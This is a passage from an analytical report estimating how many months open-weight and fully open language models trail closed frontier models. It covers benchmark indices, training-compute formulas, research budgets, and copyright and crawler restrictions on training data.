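Chatbot Arena has the opposite bias in some respects. On this website, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes determine the models' ranking. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that a few large companies had much better access to the site than everyone else. Meta privately tested 27 variants of its models before releasing Llama 4, and companies could choose to publish only their best result. Publishing only the highest of many scores makes a company's models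 look better than they are, even if all the variants are equally good, because some will score higher by chance.

Access to the data was unequal too. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the data from the Arena's conversations and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. In their experiments, training on Arena data improved a model's results on a related test by up to 112%. The ranking therefore partly reflected which developers had been able to train for it. Small groups, including most makers of fully open models, were at the greatest disadvantage. The divide was not simply between closed and open models, since Meta published the weights of Llama 4.

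### Models that closed companies keep to themselves

All these measurements compare models that the public can use. If a company has a stronger model that it has not released, the true frontier is further ahead. Epoch AI says the leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, business or competitive reasons. Raschka says these companies may have reached the scores in his comparison earlier with private models. Epoch AI's table lists one system, Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, as unreleased, with no ECI score.

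It is hard to say how many months this adds. Open-weight developers also finish their models some time before publishing them, so only the difference between the two delays affects the lag. None of this matters to users, since nobody outside the company can use the unreleased model.

### The lag depends on the skill

General indices average over skills, and the lag is longer for some skills than for others. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, with GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model. Open-weight models were about 7 months behind on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of partly built IKEA furniture. This result is less certain because the test has only 60 photos of three pieces of furniture, but models improved from 28% to 80% in ten months, which makes it easy to see which models reached a given score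 first.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has tracked their cyber skills since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. Through most of 2025, the lag had been 6 to 10 months. AISI's range overlaps with Epoch AI's, although the two organisations tested different models. Both suggest a somewhat longer lag in cyber skills than the four months Epoch AI found in general.

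Two models with the same overall score can also be good at different things. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in April that two open-weight models small enough to run on a single chip, Qwen3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, had reached the level of GPT-5, which was then eight months old. On agentic tasks, Qwen scored 55, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored 46. But on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge that penalises made-up answers, Qwen scored −42 and Gemma −45, while GPT-5 scored −10. Someone who wants an agent to operate software could reasonably say that these models had overtaken GPT-5, but they still trailed it at giving reliable facts without a web search.

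### Has the lag stayed the same, or have open models caught up?

Lambert argues that open models' lag behind closed models has held steady. In August 2026, however, Mozilla judged that open models had "caught up", with the best three points behind the leading closed model.

Much of this disagreement comes from using different measures, since a model can be both three points and three months behind. Raschka finds that Kimi K3, the open model in most of Mozilla's comparisons, was 95 days behind when its weights came out. Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) shows a similar gap in April, with the best open-weight models 6 points behind GPT-5.5 and 3 behind the best models from Google and Anthropic. A gap like this looks small on a chart that runs up to 60, but it can take months to close, and a single release can widen it. By the end of May, a new Claude model had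 extended the lead over Kimi K2.6 from 6 points to 7, according to lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026), which reproduces the company's scores.

The question of a trend is separate, and here the evidence is mixed. Raschka's lags at release show no clear direction:

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 days |
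| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 130 days |
| Kimi K3 | 2026 | 95 days |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | 64 days |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | 175 days |

Ergo was never the best open-weight model, so its lag is better evidence about American open-weight models than about the overall lag. The other lags, which span more than two years, range from two to just over four months. Epoch AI's averages of three and four months also fit Lambert's view.

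Other results suggest that the gap is narrowing. The cyber lag that AISI measures has shrunk, and so has the lag on the Intelligence Index since late 2024, although that decline starts from the doubtful figure for DeepSeek V3. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* found that the time open models took to match the first closed model of a generation halved with each generation. However, this measures how quickly open models reach a fixed target, while the best closed models keep improving. If open models match o1 faster than they matched GPT-4, they may still be as far behind the latest closed model as before, if closed models are also improving faster.

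Lambert's view seems closer to the truth for general capability. The best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by roughly two to six months for over two years, though the gap has briefly been smaller or larger. A customer who wants the most capable model still has to use a closed one, but the open models are close enough that many customers may not care.

### How far behind the fully open models are

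All of these figures are for open-weight models made by companies such as Moonshot, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Meta and Amazon. People who measure the gap give fully open models much less attention, so those models' lag has to be estimated from scattered results.

An obvious way to measure the gap in time is to find each model's score on one index, find the first closed model with the same score, and subtract the release dates. Two websites that copy data from Artificial Analysis give Intelligence Index scores. *ai2 Models* lists Olmo 3.1 32B Think at 13.9, and *Apertus 70B Instruct* lists the Swiss model at 7.7. Both scores appear to come from version 4.0, on which the best open-weight model, Kimi K2.6, scored 54 and the best closed model 61. Olmo therefore scored about a quarter as high as Kimi K2.6, and Apertus about a seventh as high.

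These scores show that the gap is large, but they are a poor guide to its length in months. Both models scored zero on the long-document test and on Terminal-Bench Hard, which has models complete tasks on a computer's command line. A model that almost succeeded would get the same zero as one that never came close. The older closed models that might match Olmo and Apertus are also crowded together at the bottom of the scale, where the DeepSeek V3 figure went wrong.

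The ECI is better suited to this, because it includes easier tests. It requires a detour through models that Epoch AI has scored.

*K2-V2*, dated 2 December 2025, reports that its model "approaches the performance of Qwen3-235B", a large open-weight model from Alibaba. Epoch AI's October 2025 table gives the first version of Qwen3-235B, from April 2025, a score of 135.5, so K2-V2 should score somewhat below that.

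The exact score matters little, because the frontier made a big jump at this point. The best closed model before September 2024 was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with 130.0. On 12 September OpenAI released o1-mini, which scored 136.8 at its highest setting. For any score between these two, the first closed model at the same level or above came out on that day:

12 September 2024 to 2 December 2025 = 446 days, or about 15 months

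**Olmo 3.1 32B Think.** Ettinger and colleagues found it roughly level with Qwen 3 32B, a smaller model from the same family as Qwen3-235B. Its ECI score is therefore probably a few points lower than 135.5, but still above 130. Olmo 3.1 came out on 12 December 2025, according to Artificial Analysis, so the calculation is almost the same:

12 September 2024 to 12 December 2025 = 456 days, or 15 months

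If the score were slightly below 130, the matching model would be Claude 3.5 Sonnet from June 2024, and the lag would be about 18 months.

**Apertus 70B.** No company's model is a convenient stand-in for Apertus, so this estimate uses a single test. Ettinger and colleagues report that the Apertus assistant answers 70.2% of MMLU's exam questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-4 report gives a score of 70.0% for GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022 and Apertus in September 2025, about 33 months later.

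The same test would put Olmo much further behind than the ECI does. Olmo 3.1 scores 86.4% on MMLU, exactly what OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in March 2023, which also gives a lag of 33 months. But MMLU mainly tests knowledge, where Olmo is weak, and leaves out competition mathematics, where Olmo is far better than GPT-4 was. A lag of 15 months seems more reasonable for Olmo's abilities as a whole, and one closer to 33 months for its knowledge.

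Most of the weaknesses in these estimates make the lag look too short. K2-V2's own developers chose the comparison with Qwen3-235B. Epoch AI also scored a stronger version of Qwen3-235B, from July 2025. If K2-V2 had come close to that version, its lag would be only about seven and a half months. But K2-V2 is behind even Qwen 3 32B on GPQA, the graduate-level science test, so the weaker version of Qwen3-235B is the better match. The comparisons behind the Olmo estimate use mostly public tests, and Ai2 had trained Olmo on data resembling some of them. None of the tests involves hours of independent work, at which both Olmo and Apertus would probably do very badly. However, almost all the tests are in English, which is unfair to Apertus.

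The score gap is also larger than the gap for company-made open-weight models. In October 2025, GPT-5's score was 150.0, so a model at 135.5 trailed it by 14.5 points. That is about twice the 7-point average gap Epoch AI found for the best open-weight models.

### K2 Horizon and the lag in late 2026

Olmo 3.1 and K2-V2 are now a year old. If they were still the best fully open models on 3 December 2026, the lag would be almost 27 months, because closed models reached their level in September 2024.

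The makers of K2-V2 have since released a much larger model. Their university, MBZUAI (2026) in Abu Dhabi, launched the K2 Horizon family on 3 September, with six models of up to 375 billion parameters. It called the family fully open, with weights, code, training data and methodology. However, the model card, *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, stated that the finished weights were available and that the data, training code and intermediate copies "will be released". Until they are, K2 Horizon is an open-weight model by the definition used here.

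The model card describes the 375-billion-parameter version as competitive with closed frontier models on agentic tasks, but it scores 18 points on the current Intelligence Index, an independent benchmark from Artificial Analysis. Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 46, and Qwen3.8 27B, an Alibaba model with less than a tenth of the parameters, scores 20.

The Progress Index gives rough limits for K2 Horizon's lag behind closed models. GLM-5.3 scores 323 on that index and leads K2 Horizon by 32 points to 18 on the Intelligence Index, so K2 Horizon is almost certainly below 323 on the Progress Index. Closed models first reached 323 on 9 June 2026, 86 days before K2 Horizon's release, so the lag was almost certainly at least 86 days. For the upper limit, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* gives the 7-billion-parameter K2 Horizon a score of 263 and Gemma 4 31B a score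 of 254. Artificial Analysis had judged Gemma 4 31B to be level with GPT-5, which was released on 7 August 2025. If the largest K2 Horizon is at least as good as the small one, it was at most about 13 months behind.

| Model | Released | Compared through | First closed model at that level | Lag at release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | September 2025 | MMLU score | GPT-3.5 in ChatGPT, November 2022 | about 33 months |
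| K2-V2 | December 2025 | Qwen3-235B on the ECI | o1-mini, September 2024 | about 15 months |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | December 2025 | Qwen 3 32B, then the ECI | o1-mini, September 2024 | 15 to 18 months |
| K2 Horizon 375B | September 2026 | Limits from the Progress Index | between GPT-5 (August 2025) and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) | 3 to 13 months |

The true figure for K2 Horizon is probably well inside this range. Qwen3.8 27B, which does slightly better than K2 Horizon on the Intelligence Index, scores 303 on the Progress Index, closer to GLM-5.3's 323 than to the small K2 Horizon's 263. By 3 December the range had moved to 6–16 months, while Kimi K3.1 Pro was 3 months behind.

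## Training compute: how much of the gap it explains

People who try to explain these lags usually start with computing power. Their argument has three premises:

1. At a given level of method, a model trained with more compute is more capable.
2. The leading closed labs use far more training compute than community projects do.
3. Better methods do not reach community projects fast enough to make up the difference.

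If all three claims are true, community-built models must trail, however good their developers are. "Method" here means everything that affects how much a model gains from each operation, including architecture, data choice and training procedure.

### How capability depends on compute

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, uses a simple relation:

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is its training compute and ln is the natural logarithm. k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures how good the methods are. Each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount of capability, so going from 10^25 to 10^26 operations helps no more than going from 10^24 to 10^25, although it takes ten times as many additional operations.

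Measuring k requires models that differ in compute but not in method. The researchers used three generations of Meta's Llama, with four models in each, and got an average k of 0.168. With that k, ten times the compute adds 0.39 to a model's capability on the paper's scale. GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65, so 0.39 is a little over a third of the difference between the two models.

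The first premise is therefore well supported, provided the methods are the same. That condition matters because BLOOM had slightly more training compute than GPT-3 and did no better. The size of the effect is less certain, because the estimates of k ranged from 0.12 for Llama 3.1 to 0.20 for Llama 2, all twelve models came from one company, and none was a reasoning model.

### How much more compute the closed labs use

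The larger Olmo 3 model took about 1.1 × 10^24 operations to train. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, or 60 times as many, and that xAI's closed model Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26, over 450 times Olmo's total. It labels both estimates speculative.

The closed labs' training compute does not rise steadily from one model to the next. OpenAI had historically used about 100 times more compute for each new generation of GPT, but Epoch AI finds that GPT-5 was trained with less than GPT-4.5. GPT-5 also scored higher than Grok 4, which was released a month earlier and trained with perhaps eight times as much compute.

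Labs usually keep their training compute secret, but Anthropic disclosed a partial figure in December 2026. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, states that most of the Claude models released that year took under 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that this includes post-training, according to backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. Apertus and K2-V2 each took about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, so most of the year's Claude models used at most about 16 times as much compute as the best-equipped community projects of 2025. In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov notes that the largest models, such as Claude Fable, could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" of the models.

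The second premise is true, then, but the ratio is smaller than people often assume. It is still large enough to matter. With equal methods, 60 times the compute would put GPT-5 ahead of Olmo 3 by

0.168 × ln 60 ≈ 0.69 units

GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 of these units apart, and 24 points apart on the ECI. At that rate, 0.69 units is about 16 points. K2-V2 trailed GPT-5 by roughly 14.5 points, and Olmo 3.1 probably trailed it by a few more. The difference in compute could account for nearly all of these gaps.

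### Turning a compute ratio into a lag

The same reasoning gives a lag in months. Suppose a closed lab has R times as much training compute as a community project, and the leading labs multiply their compute by g every year. T years ago their compute was smaller by a factor of g^T. They had only as much as the community project has today when g^T = R, which gives

T = ln R / ln g

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* does not give a value for g, but its figures imply one. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, of which better methods contributed about 0.30. If compute contributed the other 0.25, dividing by k gives ln g ≈ 1.5, so compute grew about 4.5 times a year. OpenAI's compute grew at about the same rate between GPT-3 and GPT-4. For Olmo 3 against GPT-5:

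T = ln 60 / ln 4.5 = 4.09 / 1.50 ≈ 2.7 years, or 33 months

This version assumes that the community team's methods are as old as the closed model that its own model matches. Under that assumption, Ai2 would have trained Olmo 3 with the methods of late 2022, before anyone had released a reasoning model, but it used newer methods.

The other version assumes that everyone has today's methods. Let a be the yearly gain in efficiency, so that a = 6 means a given capability takes a sixth as much compute as it did a year earlier. Each operation the community team performs is then worth a^T operations from T years ago. Its model matches the closed model of that time when g^T × a^T = R:

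T = ln R / ln(g × a)

The central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* is a = 6. For Olmo 3 this gives

T = ln 60 / ln(4.5 × 6) = 4.09 / 3.30 ≈ 1.24 years, or 15 months

The truth should lie between the two versions, since methods spread with some delay. If community teams get them D years late, the lag becomes

T = (ln R + D × ln a) / ln(g × a)

A six-month delay gives an 18-month lag, and a one-year delay gives a 21-month lag. OpenAI released its first reasoning models in September 2024, and four months later DeepSeek published R1's weights and a description of its training. Four months is therefore a plausible delay for at least one important method.

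The observed lag for Olmo 3.1 was 15 to 18 months, which fits the shared-methods version, perhaps more closely than such uncertain inputs justify. The estimated efficiency gain ranged from 1 to 50 times a year across the three Llama families, and that range alone allows any lag from 9 to 33 months. The speculative compute figure for GPT-5 matters much less, because the formula depends on the logarithm of the ratio, so doubling or halving the figure moves the result by only two and a half months. GPT-5 was four months old when Olmo 3.1 came out, and allowing for growth in the leaders' compute since then raises the predicted lag from 15 months to 17.

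Olmo's compute figure leaves out the training of the stronger models that Ai2 used to write much of Olmo's training data. Without those models, Olmo would presumably have trailed by more.

The compute-only figure of 33 months equals Olmo's lag on the MMLU exam questions. This may be more than a coincidence, because factual knowledge depends heavily on how much text a model was trained on and less on post-training. But a single test can't establish that.

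### Similar compute, very different lags

If the compute used in final training runs explained the gap, models with similar compute should have similar lags. The table applies the shared-methods formula to five models, each compared with GPT-5. The compute figures for DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 come from Epoch AI, and the others come from the rule of thumb.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | GPT-5's compute as a multiple | Predicted lag | Observed lag at release |
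|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3.1 32B Think | 1.1 × 10^24 | 60 | 15 months | 15 to 18 months |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 16 | 10 months | 7 to 8 months |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 11 | 9 months | 6 months |
| K2-V2 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10 | 9 months | 15 months |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | 10 | 9 months | about 33 months |

Kimi K2.5, K2-V2 and Apertus had almost the same training compute, but their lags range from six months to almost three years. Some of this difference comes from measurement, because the Apertus figure rests on a single English-language test, while the Kimi figure comes from the full ECI. Still, no plausible correction would make the three lags equal, and the two community-built models, K2-V2 and Apertus, had slightly more compute than Kimi.

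Differences in method probably contribute. Kimi uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, so it can be much larger than Apertus for the same computation. Moonshot also trained it to reason at length, which the Swiss team did not do with Apertus.

The formula also gives a rough answer to what more compute would have done for Olmo. Kimi K2.5 had about five times as much, which is worth

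ln 5.3 / ln 27 ≈ 0.5 years, or 6 months

Olmo 3.1, the best fully open model of late 2025, was 9 to 12 months further behind closed models than Kimi, the best open-weight model a few weeks later. On these numbers, compute in the final training run explains half to two thirds of that difference. It explains none of the gap for K2-V2 and Apertus.

### Doing more with fewer operations

According to Epoch AI's figures, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, took about 3.3 × 10^25 operations to train and scores 142.0 on the ECI. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out nine months later and scores 146.5, but took only about 4.2 × 10^24 operations, roughly an eighth as many. The confidence intervals of the two scores overlap, so the true lead may be smaller than 4.5 points, but even a tie would mean that DeepSeek matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet with far less compute.

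An efficiency gain of six times a year amounts to about fourfold over those nine months. DeepSeek needed an eightfold gain just to draw level, which is equivalent to about 15 times a year. That rate is above the central estimate but within the range given in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. For only the most efficient models at each date, the paper estimates a gain of 9 times a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

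Efficiency used to improve more slowly, at least in image classification, where researchers first measured it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that matching AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, took 44 times less compute by 2019, an efficiency gain of about 1.7 times a year.

The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't affect the first premise, which is about models with equal methods. It does count against the third, because within nine months DeepSeek, with far less compute, had found or copied methods good enough to overtake a leading lab's earlier model. But DeepSeek is well funded and has a large research staff, and none of the community projects has done the same.

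In Anthropic's disclosure, Kaplan similarly writes that better algorithms have dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years, although he also regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for research. Comparing models after pretraining and again after all their training is one way to see the effect of methods. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text, so lower is better, and later reinforcement learning does not affect it. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its reasoning model o3 but scored 137, compared with 149 for o3.

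Those gains came after pretraining, but even a small team with good post-training may find them hard to reproduce. Large-scale reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute, and the best methods may not be public. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic has methods that even other leading labs lack.

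Faster progress in methods makes that secrecy more important. In the formula with a delay, the lag T approaches D as a grows. With very rapid progress, a community project would trail by however long it takes to learn the new methods, and its smaller computers would hardly matter.

Progress in pretraining appears to have sped up. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined OpenAI's published figures for 13 of its models on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. Since about February 2026, the logarithm of the models' perplexity, a measure of pretraining loss, has fallen about seven times faster than from 2022 through 2025. Radar Digital adds that measures of overall capability have not sped up nearly as much, and researchers do not agree on why. Until they do, the yearly factors used above are best treated as describing the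 period up to 2025.

### The compute that final-run figures leave out

Defenders of the compute argument can reasonably reply that these figures mostly cover the run that produced the finished model. A lab also needs compute before that run to find out which methods work.

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million, roughly 10%, went to the final training runs of models it released. The rest paid for experiments at different scales, synthetic data, basic research and other development work. The 10% figure is uncertain because it combines press reports of OpenAI's total spending with Epoch AI's own estimates of what each model cost to train. But Epoch AI has since found that other AI labs also use more computing for experiments than for final training runs.

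OpenAI's computing for everything except final runs therefore cost about 1,600 times as much in 2024 as the $2.75 million of chip time used for Olmo 3, and such spending has grown quickly since. Josh You calculates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Much of that went to serving customers rather than research, but the entire $152 million programme behind Ai2's new machines would still cover only about a day and a half of the total.

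How much a shortage of experiments slows a team down is hard to measure. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a simple model that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt proposed:

progress in methods ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Staff and research compute are not much use without each other, because a team needs both good ideas and the means to test them. A team with the same staff as another but a hundredth of its research compute would progress at 100^−0.45, or about an eighth, of the other's speed. The exponents are assumptions, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast.

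A shortage of compute has limited community projects. EleutherAI did not have enough to search for good training settings for GPT-NeoX-20B, and even Ai2 worked out its Olmo 3 training recipe mainly on smaller models.

This reply preserves much of the compute argument, because it means that the closed labs' better methods come partly from compute. But a follower does not have to repeat the leader's failed experiments. Epoch AI notes that a competitor who learns what works at the frontier could reproduce the results for a fraction of the original cost. Compute for experiments therefore gives the leaders an advantage only as long as they can keep the results to themselves.

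### What DeepSeek thinks open models lack

In *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) argues that closed models had been improving faster than open ones in the preceding months and that the gap appeared to be widening. It attributes the gap to three weaknesses of open models.

The first is attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to earlier ones. In the standard design, doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation attention requires. Serving long inputs therefore takes a lot of compute, and so does post-training, because reasoning models and agents produce very long outputs.

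DeepSeek-V3.2 reduces the computation that attention needs. A small component called an indexer scores all the earlier tokens, and the main model attends only to the 2,048 with the highest scores, or about one in 60 near the end of a 128,000-token document. The indexer still processes every earlier token, but with much less calculation. DeepSeek added this design to an existing model, first training the indexer on 2.1 billion tokens to imitate the original attention and then training the whole model on another 944 billion. Changing this one component took about a sixth as many tokens as Ai2 used to train Olmo 3. DeepSeek found no substantial loss of quality on short or long texts.

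The second weakness is too little compute for post-training, which limits open models on hard tasks. DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 10% of its pretraining budget. The company used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialist models for areas such as mathematics, programming and web search, then trained the final model on their answers. It then trained that model for thousands more steps with reinforcement learning.

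Olmo's share was similar to DeepSeek's. The extra 21 days of reinforcement learning that produced Olmo 3.1 Think took about 12% as much chip time as pretraining. But DeepSeek's pretraining was much larger, so a similar share amounted to several times as much reinforcement learning. Ai2 stopped while its model was still improving because it had no more compute to spare, which is direct evidence for the compute argument.

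The timing of recent progress also suggests that this stage matters. According to Epoch AI, the best models began improving almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and the leading labs turned to reinforcement learning.

The third weakness is in agents. *DeepSeek-V3.2* reports that open models lag markedly behind closed ones in following instructions and handling unfamiliar tasks when they use tools. To address this, DeepSeek generated more than 1,800 simulated environments with 85,000 difficult prompts and trained the model in them. Compute alone would not have been enough, because the training also required software that could generate so many varied tasks and check the results.

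DeepSeek stood to benefit from this diagnosis, since V3.2 offered a remedy for each of the three problems. Its claim that the gap was widening is also doubtful as a general statement, because Epoch AI's averages show no clear increase in the lag. Its account of the three weaknesses is more convincing, partly because DeepSeek was admitting that its rivals were ahead. The "open-source" models it was describing came from companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot. Community projects have the same problems more severely, although Ai2 has started to reduce the amount of computation attention requires with the hybrid design of Olmicro.

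### What academics have to work with

The Olmo 3 and Apertus teams had exceptional equipment by academic standards. In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 researchers at 35 institutions for *$100K or 100 Days*, a study of pretraining on academic budgets. Two thirds rated their satisfaction with their computing resources at three out of five or lower. Only about a tenth had access to H100s, which had been on the market for around two years. A typical researcher could use one to eight chips at a time. At the speed per chip that Ai2 achieved, eight H100s would take about 12 years to repeat Olmo 3's pretraining.

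Khandelwal and colleagues were fairly optimistic about smaller models. EleutherAI had trained the one-billion-parameter Pythia on 64 chips in three days, and Khandelwal's team found that four chips could train it in 18 days with better-tuned software.

In an earlier survey, *The Main Resource is the Human* (April 2023), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology asked more than 400 AI researchers what limited their work. More of them cited a shortage of skilled people than a shortage of compute. Most respondents were not trying to build large language models, though, so the two surveys don't necessarily conflict.

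Small clusters also restrict which methods academics can discover. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help little, or even do harm, in small training runs and become useful only in large ones. In his example, which has invented numbers, using only some of a model's parameters for each token makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and four times as efficient at 10^25. If many methods behave this way, a small project gains less from them than a large one even when both know about them, and the shared-methods formula overestimates community-built models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that efficiency gains are the same at every scale because it lacked enough data to test this.

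At Olmo's training speed, eight H100s would take about nine hours to complete a run of 10^20 operations and over a century to complete one of 10^25. A university group that tried Davidson's hypothetical method would have measured a 10% improvement and might reasonably have dropped it.

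## Training data: web text, paid experts and user records

Compute can't explain why Apertus is so much weaker than K2-V2, but data may be part of the reason. Developers need text for pretraining, and examples and exercises for post-training. Those who run a popular service also have records of how people use the model. A closed lab might have an advantage in any of these, because it can buy data that a university can't afford or because the rules are harder on groups that publish their data.

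### Why publishing a dataset invites legal claims

Copyright protects most of the text on the web, so a developer who publishes a training dataset needs a separate legal justification for distributing copies. Authors can also search an open dataset for their own books, whereas they have to guess from a closed model's answers whether it was trained on them.

Shawn Presser, an independent developer, released Books3 in 2020 to give small groups the kind of data he believed OpenAI was using. It contained roughly 197,000 books from a pirate library. EleutherAI included it in the Pile. In 2023 the Rights Alliance, a Danish anti-piracy group, got the site hosting Books3 to remove it. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) cites takedown notices against the Pile as an example of how unlicensed text makes it hard for developers to share their data.

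Companies also trained on Books3. Meta named it as a source in the LLaMA paper, and a group of authors cited that disclosure when they sued Meta in July 2023. Later that month, Meta described the training text for Llama 2 only as a new mix of publicly available data. Meta has not said that the lawsuit was why it gave less detail.

Secrecy gives only partial protection, because a US court can order a company that is sued to hand over internal records. Authors who sued Anthropic learned this way that it had downloaded millions of pirated books.

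### What the courts have decided

In that case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use but building a library of pirated copies was not, as Techdirt's *Judge Alsup* (2025) reports. Fair use is a US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, about 545 times the estimated chip-time cost of Olmo 3. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) reports that the court approved the settlement in July 2026.

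Alsup also accepted that Anthropic could buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. A nonprofit could do this on a smaller scale, but it couldn't publish the scans, so its model wouldn't be fully open.

In *Kadrey v. Meta*, decided the same week, another judge ruled for Meta, mainly because the authors had not shown that its models harmed the market for their books. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* (2026) stresses that both decisions depended on the facts presented in each case, so another developer can't rely on either.

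The first decision from a US appeals court went against the developer, Ross Intelligence. Ross had built a search tool that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, and had trained it on material from Westlaw, a legal database owned by Thomson Reuters. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that on 29 September 2026 the Third Circuit held that copyright protected 2,243 of Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law, and that using them to train a competing product was not fair use.

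Lawyers disagree about how broadly this decision applies. Mills reads it as ruling out fair use wherever a market for licensing the data exists or is emerging. That seems too broad, since the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. In *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, Madigan (2026) argues that the reasoning still threatens generative AI companies, though he writes for an association of copyright owners.

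For a small project, the cost of a lawsuit may matter more than the legal doctrine. Ross closed its service in 2021, five years before it lost the appeal, citing the expense of the case.

EU law is somewhat more favourable to open projects. A 2019 directive lets anyone copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, meaning automated analysis, unless the owner has opted out. Research organisations have a separate exception that owners can't opt out of. A German photographer sued LAION, a nonprofit that had published a dataset of links to images, and lost in a Hamburg court in 2024 and again on appeal in 2025. Because the dataset didn't contain the images themselves, the rulings are less reassuring for a project that publishes text.

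In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics they could reproduce, and that the copyright exception for text and data mining did not cover those copies. If higher courts agree, publishing a model's weights could also count as distributing copies, which would affect open-weight developers more than closed ones.

The EU's highest court has not ruled on training. A Hungarian web publisher brought the court's first case on generative AI, against Google, and the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) summarises the advice in that case. On 3 November, the court's adviser, Maciej Szpunar, recommended that it decline to answer the questions about training, because nothing showed that Google had trained on the publisher's articles. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar,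 2026) discusses training anyway. It accepts that training involves copying and appears to place training within the text and data mining exception, but it doesn't bind the court.

### Websites that turn crawlers away

Website owners can also try to stop developers from collecting their text. Most do this with robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. The file has no legal force of its own, but many crawlers follow it.

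*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) examined 14,000 web domains that feed three open text collections (C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma). In mid-2023, about 1% of the tokens came from sites that completely blocked the crawler of at least one AI developer or web archive. By April 2024, the share was 5 to 7%. Among tokens from the largest sites, it was 20 to 33%, up from under 3% a year earlier. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, but crawlers rarely take account of them.

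These figures overstate what any one developer loses, because a site counted as restricted even if it blocked only one organisation. Among C4's largest sites, blocks on OpenAI covered 25.9% of tokens, blocks on Common Crawl 13.3%, and blocks on Meta 4.1%.

Longpre and colleagues expected another 2 to 4% of all tokens to become restricted by April 2025. There is no exact update to that forecast, but restrictions have kept growing. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, checked the million most visited websites in August and September 2025. OpenAI's training crawler was blocked by 10.6% of them and by a quarter of the top thousand, and 9.5% of the million blocked Common Crawl.

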